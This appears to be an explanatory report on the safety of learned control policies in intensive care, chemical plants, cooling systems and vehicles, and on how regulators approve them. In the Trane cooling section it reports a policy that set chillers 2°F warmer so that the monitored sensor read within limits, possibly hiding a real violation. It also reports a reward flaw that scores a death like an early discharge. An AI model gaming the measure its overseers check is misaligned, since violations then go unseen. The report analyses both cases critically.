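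Researchers used records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to train a policy that recommends when to start vasopressin for patients in shock, and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. It would also have started the drug earlier, a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at a lower norepinephrine dose. When doctors' decisions matched the policy, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower after adjustment (95 percent interval, 9 to 27 percent). If following the policy caused that whole difference, it would reduce mortality from 41 percent to about 36 percent.

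Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for confounding by repeating the analysis with outcomes and treatment rules that should show no effect, and found no false positives. They also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on an intensive-care website, it would have to raise the odds of both the treatment and the outcome by at least 46 percent. A factor that strong is plausible in intensive care, where doctors also consider heart scans and how quickly colour returns to pressed skin, neither of which was available to the policy. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes the assumption that there is no hidden confounding as "rarely true" in this kind of work.

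The reward raises another problem. The policy earned 1 point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 for a death, along with smaller rewards for improving measurements. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours then scores the same as one who dies after 44, since 44 − 20 = 24. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave equal weight to every part of the reward except death, the learned policy no longer scored better than doctors. The training method also did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, so it lacked the limit to familiar treatments described earlier.

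Previous randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Defenders of the new rule can reply that those trials did not test this timing, and that a rule tailored to each patient might help where a uniform one did not. A randomised trial could settle this, but it would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41 to 36 percent.

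### Doctors as guards

In hospital systems of this kind, the doctor is often the last safeguard against unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this safeguard works with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, which had a mannequin, a monitor and a screen of dosing advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made a third of it unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses.

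The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. The figure rises to 92 percent if it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29 percent of the safe recommendations. Suppose a real system gave 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 were unsafe. At these rates, doctors would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and miss 17, and they would also stop 2,871 safe ones. Only about 3 percent of their interventions would prevent unsafe treatment.

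Doctors could be worse at rejecting unsafe advice in real conditions, because those in the simulation were under no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme enough to be fairly obvious. Unsafe advice was also common in the simulation, whereas a doctor who has accepted hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking carefully. Acceptance of RL-DITR's advice increased with use, reaching 77.5 percent in a repeat review at least two weeks after the first. This increase could reflect justified trust or less careful checking, and adoption rates alone are not enough to tell which. The same applies to the 98.9 percent adoption rate for iNCDSS.

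Explanations did not seem to help much. Eye-tracking showed that doctors looked more at the advice screen when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or the patient's chart and monitor. After each doctor decided on one unsafe recommendation, a researcher playing a nurse tried to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted the unsafe treatment.

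In a larger experiment on less obvious errors, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US doctors up to six difficult written cases each. An AI system ranked treatments by predicted mortality, without using reinforcement learning. It had scored better than clinicians overall on past records, but not in some groups of complex cases. In the experiment, experts rated its top recommendation optimal only 31.8 percent of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for unaided doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

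A count of acceptances and rejections would understate how well these doctors guarded against poor recommendations, because they often changed one to a similar but better treatment. But the system's recommendations also swayed them. They picked the recommended treatment 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for unaided doctors, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

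Another group saw only a list of treatments to avoid. When the list wrongly included good treatments, doctors' use of them fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent of decisions. Even a warning that doctors are free to ignore can therefore keep a patient from getting a needed treatment, much as the insulin cap did for the second patient.

Software and doctors are suited to catching different errors. A fixed cap could have blocked the extreme overdoses in the simulated ward before any doctor saw them. Doctors could then concentrate on moderate doses that are wrong for a particular patient, often for reasons missing from the record.

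## Operating limits and the record in plants and buildings

In the insulin trials, a doctor was the main safeguard against a bad dose. Chemical plants use a series of separate safeguards, most of them automatic, which engineers developed long before anyone used a learned policy to control a valve.

A heated vessel might be designed to run at 5 bar, with a rated limit of 10 bar. The first safeguards act on the controller's commands. A *bound* keeps its pressure target between 4 and 6 bar, and a *rate limit* stops the target from changing by more than 0.1 bar a minute. If the measured pressure still reaches 7 bar, an alarm alerts an operator. At 8 bar, an automatic shutdown cuts off the heat. Just below 10 bar, a spring-loaded relief valve opens without any electronics. The vessel may also have an *interlock*, which blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, such as starting the heater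 while the vessel is empty.

An independent safeguard such as the alarm, the interlock or the shutdown is called a *protection layer*. The shutdown system normally has its own sensor, computer and valve, so it still works if the control system fails. It responds only to the measured pressure, whereas the guards described earlier examine the action a policy proposes. It therefore has to trip early enough for the heating to stop before the pressure reaches the limit.

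### Safety integrity levels

Two international standards, IEC 61508 and its version for process plants, IEC 61511, grade automatic safety functions by how rarely they fail. These grades are called *safety integrity levels*, or SILs.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
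| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The middle column applies to functions that the plant needs at most once a year, such as most emergency shutdowns. The last column applies to functions in frequent or constant use.

Engineers estimate the overall risk by multiplying the layers together. Suppose the vessel's control system fails in a dangerous way once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in 10, the shutdown is at the weak end of SIL 2 and fails one time in 100, and the relief valve also fails one time in 100. The expected rate of ruptures is

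0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

or one in a million years.

The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose half of the control failures happen because a pressure sensor sticks at 5 bar, and the alarm and the shutdown use the same sensor. In those cases only the relief valve is left, so the rupture rate is at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per year, or one in 2,000 years, which is 500 times the original estimate.

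Separate sensors help, but they don't guarantee independence. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck during filling, so the alarms that relied on it didn't sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it wasn't working either. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

A learned policy mainly affects the first number in the calculation. If it saves energy by running close to the limits and causes a dangerous rise in pressure once a month instead of once in ten years, the estimated risk goes up 120-fold, even though every layer works as well as before. The shutdown may also be needed more than once a year, in which case the middle column of the table no longer applies to it. Plants therefore need to count how often a policy sets off alarms and shutdowns, even when no harm follows.

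### Keeping a robot away from people

Factory robots that share a space with people need a limit on distance. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, now part of the robot safety standard ISO 10218, gives the minimum separation as

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

where v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop and B is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions.

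Engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 m. With C = 0.2 m and Z = 0.1 m, the required separation is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4 m. If the robot slows to 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, 0.66 m is enough.

A safety controller can enforce this distance whatever policy moves the robot. The policy can also learn to avoid a full stop by slowing down as someone approaches. As with safe following distances for cars, the result depends on the assumed values. Someone who runs at 3 m/s covers an extra 0.7 m before the faster robot has stopped.

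### Why learned policies usually set targets

Bloor and colleagues describe plant automation as a hierarchy. At the bottom, simple controllers hold temperatures, flows and pressures at their set-points. Above them, software adjusts the set-points to save money as prices and demand change.

A learned policy fits most easily into the upper level, where it sets targets that are easy to check. The simple controllers can then respond to disturbances between the policy's decisions and hold the last target if the policy crashes. The shutdown system stays exactly as engineers certified it, and safety standards leave little room for a neural network inside it.

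Protection layers mainly guard against fires, explosions and toxic releases. They don't stop a policy from making an impure product or switching a pump on and off so often that it wears out early. They can also miss slow drift. If mineral deposits gradually block a cooling pipe, a policy can compensate by pumping a little more water each week, and the temperature will look normal until the pump reaches full power. Engineers have to address these problems with separate constraints, such as product tests, minimum running times and alarms on long-term trends.

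### Four years on a distillation column

In the longest-running case, the policy unusually moves the valves itself. At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not done this well.

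The plant's owner and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, introduced the policy in steps. They trained it in a simulator of the plant, then compared its decisions with past records and live readings. For six months, operators reviewed the valve settings it recommended and typed in the ones they accepted. The policy then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown still active. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, an ENEOS manager says the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

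The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. According to the ENEOS manager, nobody had to take over and all the product met its specification. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

The policy was put back into operation after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems in that time, although outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between seasons. It also reports that steam use was 40 percent lower than under manual control. That figure covers only the steam used to keep the liquid level steady, and it compares the policy with earlier operation, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March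 2023. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, without problems related to the model, according to the company.

The number of policies this record covers isn't entirely clear. Yokogawa's customer account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the 35-day run. However, the 2023 statement lists as a strength that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but the first 35 days and the following year are evidence about different versions.

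All of this evidence comes from the companies. Yokogawa (2022) gives useful detail about the checks before the first run, but none of these accounts reports the number of alarms or interlock trips, or how often the rule-based limits corrected the policy.

Four years without a dangerous failure would still be too short a record to justify replacing a protection layer. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so by the rule of three the true rate of dangerous failures could still be as high as one per 12,000 hours. A SIL 1 function in constant use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this from operating experience alone would take about 34 years without a failure.

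Yokogawa has since expanded to larger plants. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several learned policies that jointly control the removal of acid gases at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Cook (2025), the plant has used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5 percent less power. These are early company figures, and Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* notes that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

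On November 19, 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM, its main plant control system, with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). This should make learned control much easier to install. But the six months of supervised use at Yokkaichi tested one policy on one column, so each buyer would need its own period of supervised use.

### Cooling two buildings

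The trials with Trane, a supplier of building equipment, provide more independent detail about methods, although the researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a learned policy on two cooling plants, one at a university and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the policy chose which equipment to run and set-points such as the chilled water temperature, which could be between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C).

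The policy had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. At each step, software generated up to 100,000 actions that satisfied the first group. Ten neural networks then predicted how much energy each action would use and how it would affect the sensor readings. An action stayed on the list only if, for each reading with an upper limit,

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is how much they vary and u is the limit. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.2. If σ is 0.5, the action passes at 44.7. If σ is 1, it fails at 45.2. From the remaining actions, the policy usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty. In 5 percent of steps it tried another promising action to collect data.

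The margin protects against errors that make the networks' outputs differ, but all ten networks were trained on the same records, so they can also make the same error.

Trane's older rule-based controller took over if no action passed or if the policy exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, and people could switch the policy off at any time. Luo and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened. A count would also need some interpretation, because some handovers came from badly written constraints. The 59 constraints sometimes contradicted each other and left no permitted action, and sometimes blocked actions that the old controller took routinely. The building managers had never had to write their limits so precisely before, and the engineers relaxed several of them during the trials.

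Each trial lasted three months, and the policy and the old controller ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand, which makes this comparison much stronger than the one at ENEOS. The policy used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Both controllers sometimes violated the limits on sensor readings, at similar rates, partly because some limits were too tight.

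The networks retrained every day on the latest data, so no single policy ran for three months, and the savings are evidence for the whole procedure rather than for any one policy. To check new models, the engineers changed one setting at a time and tested whether the predicted energy use changed as it should. These tests had shown that the predictions of early versions depended on factors such as the weather and hardly at all on the settings. Their average error had still been low because the old controller rarely changed its settings.

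The engineers also used a fixed set of rules, rather than the networks, to choose how many chillers to run. Chillers wear out if they switch on and off too often, so each had to wait two hours between changes, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the main water pipe, but each chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for poor calibration, and it does save energy if the main sensor is accurate. But if the chiller's sensor is accurate, the water is 2°F too warm and the log shows no violation. This would probably cause only mild discomfort in a building, but a reactor's operators would need a third measurement to determine which sensor was right.

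### A heating network in Darmstadt

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent field test, with worse results, on a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Every three minutes, a learned policy sets targets for a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fuelled units that produce both heat and electricity. The existing local controls still operate the pumps and valves. During production, the temperature in a buffer tank has to stay between 45 and 85°C. If it leaves that range, a rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back within it.

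The table compares the policy with the rule-based controller in a 90-day simulation and in three-day tests of the real system.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: policy | Real system: rules | Real system: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
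| Average run of heat-and-power units, hours | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

The policy cut costs by 18 percent in the simulation but raised them by about 4 percent in the real factory. It also supplied water much further below the target temperature. Three days is too short to conclude much from the small cost difference, especially since the tests began under different conditions, but the temperature difference is harder to dismiss.

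The simulator had looked fairly accurate, with two-day totals for electricity and gas within 6 percent of the measured values. But a total can be right even when the timing is wrong, and a policy that decides when to store heat depends on timing. Several of the simulator's parameters had also ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges during calibration, which often means that their values are making up for something the model leaves out.

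A single limit on wear may not be enough. A rule required heat-and-power units to stay on for at least three hours after starting. The simulated policy obeyed it, but their average run was less than a third as long as under the old controller, which means more starts and probably more wear.

Lademann and colleagues describe the real operation as stable, but they don't report how often the fallback took over. The policy's results include any time the fallback was in control, so the policy alone might have done worse.

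### Did Google use reinforcement learning?

Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google cut cooling energy by 40 percent with neural networks introduced in 2016, and says these networks learn control strategies through reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) also describes Google's system as reinforcement learning. As noted earlier, Rawat's survey does not accept this without a public primary source.

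DeepMind (2016) describes one of at least two data-centre systems. It used neural networks trained on different operating scenarios to give recommendations to staff, who carried them out. The system may not have used reinforcement learning, since a supervised predictor combined with a search for the best settings would also fit the description.

By 2018, software was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions. The software then chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied the safety constraints, and a local control system checked that action again. Operators could take over at any time. The article never uses the term "reinforcement learning", and its description could also apply to predictive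 control.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, describes a third Google project. They call their controller a reinforcement-learning agent, but it learns a linear model of the server floor and uses it to plan at every step. Under the definitions used here, that is predictive control with a learned model. To explore cautiously, the software varied fan speeds and water valves at random for three hours, but only within a safe range and by a limited amount every 30 seconds. The resulting model led to about 7 percent lower running costs than one based on a week of ordinary records, in which the settings had barely changed.

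The 2018 system probably used reinforcement learning. The best evidence is one sentence in which Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that their "core RL algorithm" is similar to the one that controlled Google's data centres. In the Trane version, the networks learn from experience what happens after each action, the policy picks the best action, and the new results improve the networks. That counts as reinforcement learning, although it looks only 15 minutes ahead. This evidence does not cover the 2016 tool.

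The label matters less than usual for safety because the limits in this design are explicit. Engineers can read them and test the predictions behind them, much as they would with predictive control.

Gamble and Gao report that Google's savings were about 30 percent compared with the period before AI control, up from 12 percent at launch nine months earlier. They did not alternate controllers as the Trane trials did, so the figure may include the effects of other improvements. They had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

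### Violations, overrides and shutdowns

Energy savings are the headline result in most of these cases, while the evidence on safety is much thinner.

| Site | Evidence | Comparison | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Company statements | Earlier manual control | No takeovers in 35 days, no later problems, no counts of alarms or corrections |
| Fadhili gas plant | Company statements | Before installation | Less manual intervention, but no published count |
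| Trane buildings | Research paper | Alternate days | Violations at a similar rate to the old controller, handovers not counted |
| Darmstadt factory | Research paper | Separate three-day tests | Larger temperature shortfall, fallback use not counted |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Company statement | Earlier operation | Safety mechanisms described, no counts |

An operator could fill most of these gaps from existing logs, since plant control systems normally record alarms, trips and changes of control mode.

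### Learning only the settings of a recipe

Some engineers limit the risk by giving the policy less to decide. Many chemical and pharmaceutical plants work in batches and follow an *operating recipe*, a fixed series of steps with numbers that an expert has chosen. A simple recipe might be to fill a tank at a set rate to a set level, wait, and then drain it. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) keeps the steps and uses reinforcement learning only to choose the numbers.

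The test used a simulated reactor that makes a polymer. The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to aim for, and how strongly the temperature controllers should react. The policy uses the reactor's current state to choose the numbers for each phase. Ordinary PID controllers, the same general type as in the Medtronic insulin pump, then regulate the temperature. A policy that acted directly every 30 seconds would have to make 600 decisions in a five-hour batch.

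Brandner and Lucia trained policies with three different rewards and tested the best policy for each reward on 50 batches. None of these policies violated a limit, and on average they finished a batch more than an hour sooner than a fixed recipe. The researchers also trained 288 policies to control the reactor directly. Only 58 of these completed all 50 batches, and the safest of the 58 violated limits in 1.54 percent of the states it reached.

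By the rule of three, fifty batches without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 6 percent. Training used penalties to discourage violations of the limits, which doesn't guarantee that the policy will respect them. Experts can approve a range for each value, but two acceptable values may be dangerous together, such as a fast feed and a slow-reacting temperature controller. The method also can't discover a better sequence of steps, because the recipe fixes the sequence.

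Other researchers similarly use reinforcement learning to tune the simple controllers at the bottom of the hierarchy. Bloor and colleagues describe one approach that trains on many simulated processes so that it can quickly tune a controller for a new process, and another that builds the structure of a PID controller into the policy.

The practical advantage of a recipe is that an operator can check it by reading a handful of numbers before each phase begins and comparing them with those from previous batches. An operator couldn't review a new valve position every few seconds. Brandner and Lucia have tested their method only in simulation and plan to try it on a real process next.

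## Safety cases and what regulators accept

Nobody can approve a neural network by reading its weights, so its developer has to persuade a regulator or buyer with a mixture of proofs, test results and service records. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. It consists of claims, such as "the car stops for school buses", evidence, and explanations of why the evidence supports the claims.

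Offshore oil operators in the UK have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. In Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, says carmakers now have to state why the system is safe in its operating domain, along with the arguments, data, assumptions and remaining risk.

### A safety case for a factory shuttle

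Suppose a learned policy drives a shuttle around a factory at up to 8 m/s, and a guard brakes if the shuttle gets too close to an obstacle. The developer claims that the shuttle will hit a stationary obstacle at most once in 100,000 hours.

The guard allows for a response time of half a second, braking of only 4 m/s² and a distance error of 1 m. At full speed, the shuttle covers 4 m before it brakes and 8 m while braking, so with the 1 m error included, the guard acts at a measured distance of 13 m.

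| Step in the argument | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The guard stops the shuttle in time if its assumptions hold | Proof | True for every case in the model |
| The brakes achieve 4 m/s² | Tests with full loads on wet floors | True in the tested conditions |
| The guard's sensor detects obstacles in time | 3,000 staged obstacles, none missed | At most 1 miss in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
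| The policy rarely approaches an obstacle too fast | 10,000 hours with a supervisor on board, who counted 50 cases | About once in 200 hours |

Multiplying the last two results gives one collision in 200,000 hours, half the permitted rate.

The multiplication is the weakest step, because it assumes that the guard detects obstacles that fool the policy at least as reliably as it detects the staged ones. Suppose 5 of the 50 cases involved low grey pallets, and the guard's sensor misses one such pallet in ten. The shuttle would then hit a pallet about once in 20,000 hours, five times the permitted rate. At that rate, there would still be a 61 percent chance of no collision in the 10,000 supervised hours, so the developer could easily have missed the problem. The developer could strengthen the case by recreating all 50 situations and testing the guard on each many times.

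### The UN driving regulations

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted two sets of rules that require carmakers to produce a safety case for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. The UN Regulation is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

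The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice dated July 30 gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a shorter wait of roughly one month.

Under the rules, auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how it finds hazards, assigns responsibility and handles changes. The manufacturer must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. The authority reviews the safety case and may run tests of its own. After sale, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report serious events, and each vehicle must record safety data.

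The rules require vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and to pose no unreasonable risk, but they set no numerical threshold. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard, and no single approach would be preferred. Waymo's published comparison is with average drivers, so the company would have to argue separately that its cars match a careful driver.

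### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves them before sale. According to NHTSA, companies may deploy automated vehicles that meet existing federal standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how software drives. The main checks on driving behaviour are therefore recalls after sale and state rules, such as California's freeway restriction on Waymo.

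NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) divided possible federal rules into engineering measures, which concern what the vehicle does, and process measures, which concern how the company develops it. The agency is now working on the first kind. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency will define "behavioral competencies" with tests, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. He aims to finish before the current presidential term ends in January 2029.

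The UN template does not change US law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, and to give written notice if it decides it cannot. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

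### China's combination of reviews and tests

China has gone further towards combining the two approaches. Its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers systems that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and systems that don't need a person to take over within their operating domain (Level 4). Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes three checks: an assessment of the company, a review of its safety documents, and tests by an outside organisation on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

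Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that the standard also includes uniform test scenarios, which the UN rules lack, so different companies' cars will face the same situations. Test mileage will count for less. *告别单一里程竞赛 安全自证成自动驾驶行业准入核心门槛* (殷 and 龚, 2026) describes it as supporting material under the standard, since it shows how much a system has been tested but not that it is safe.

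A draft road traffic law would add a test of whether the car obeys traffic rules, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that its compiler prepared with language models and calls "not authoritative". The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the system was driving, unless it could prove that the system was not to blame. This would apply even if nobody was hurt, for example each time a car passed a stopped school bus.

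### Dosing advice and insulin pumps

In medicine, the first legal issue is whether the software counts as a medical device. A 2016 US law excludes some software that advises health professionals from this category. One condition for exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. A table of dosing rules could meet this condition, but a neural network that outputs only a vasopressor dose probably could not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, but the condition still applies because it is part of the law.

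Doctors might not review the software's advice even when they can, as the eye-tracking in the simulated intensive-care ward suggested. A company relying on this exemption therefore still needs evidence of how doctors behave when the software is wrong.

The EU classifies medical software largely by the harm it could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of the four main risk classes, and is in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that advises on vasopressors for septic shock would probably be in class III, even with a doctor making every decision. Automated insulin pumps are also in class III, whereas the FDA put the Control-IQ insulin-dosing software in its middle class, with special requirements.

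### AI inside and outside the safety function

From January 20, 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines that contain such systems. A learned program that decides when a robot must stop for a person could fall under this rule. A policy that only chooses the robot's path, while a conventional controller enforces the separation distance, would generally not. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers a network that learns before sale and never changes afterwards.

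The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it covers AI medical devices and AI safety components in machinery if the device or machine needs an outside assessment. The act set August 2, 2027 as the starting date for these products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

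ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, makes a similar distinction in more technical detail, separating AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The ENEOS column, with its separate interlocks and emergency shutdown, uses the second design. Engineers can assess these safeguards, including their integrity levels, under existing standards. If the network decided when to shut the column down, they would have to show that the network was reliable enough.

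TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements that an assessor can enforce. ISO and IEC planned to supply requirements in a successor, TS 22440. A catalogue entry for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* lists that project as deleted on May 6, 2024, but the committee continued the work in separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

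### What survives retraining

Retraining is the hardest case for all these approval systems. ISO/IEC warn that continuously improving a model undermines earlier verification, because the system's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. However, retraining weakens some parts of a safety case more than others. If the factory shuttle gets a new policy but keeps its guard, sensors and brakes, much of its safety case still holds.

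| Evidence | Does it still apply to the new policy? |
|---|---|
| Proof about the guard | Yes |
| Brake tests | Yes, if the new policy doesn't overheat or wear out the brakes |
| Sensor tests | Partly, because the new policy may approach obstacles from untested angles |
| Count of approaches that were too fast | No |
| Audit of the company | Yes, if the company followed the audited process |

If the policy changes, a proof about its network would have to be run again, which may take seconds or hours. Service data take much longer to replace. This is a strong practical reason to base as much of the safety argument as possible on a guard that stays the same.

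A regulator can approve a plan for making new versions of a system instead of reviewing each version. The FDA calls this a *predetermined change control plan*. Under its guidance, the company describes the planned changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the risks. If a new version follows the approved plan, the company does not need to make another submission.

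For a hospital insulin adviser, such a plan might allow retraining on new records but keep the dose cap fixed. Each new version would have to predict glucose at least as well as the previous version for patients whose records were not used in training, and it could not recommend larger doses than the previous version for patients at risk of low glucose. Extending the adviser to pregnant patients would normally need a new submission, because it changes which patients the device is for.

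Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that a company specifies in advance and that the original assessment covers do not count as substantial modifications. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard can trigger a new assessment. Current EU medical device rules have no full equivalent of the FDA's change plan, and changes that could affect the safety of a class III device generally need approval. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change plans to these rules.

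A change plan depends on the quality of its tests. If a company uses the same 500 patient records to decide whether each of 20 versions is acceptable, one version may pass by luck, and developers may gradually fit the system to those records. The company should therefore replace the records with ones from other patients from time to time.

Staged release covers some of what those tests miss. Suppose the factory first installs the new policy in a few shuttles and runs them for 1,000 hours. It counts approaches that are too fast, because waiting for collisions would take far longer. At the old rate, it would expect five, and it decides to withdraw the new policy if there are ten or more. A policy as good as the old one would fail this test about 3 percent of the time, while one that made three times as many fast approaches would fail about 93 percent of the time.

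This early warning works only for failures that someone counts. If the new policy more often drives at pallets that neither the guard nor the supervisor detects, the first sign may be a collision. In-service reporting then limits how long the fault continues, provided the company can quickly restore the old version. Investigators also need a record of which version was driving to tell whether the update caused the problem.

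### Process review or pass-or-fail tests

The UN rules favour reviewing a company's methods over fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) quotes a meeting report in which a co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

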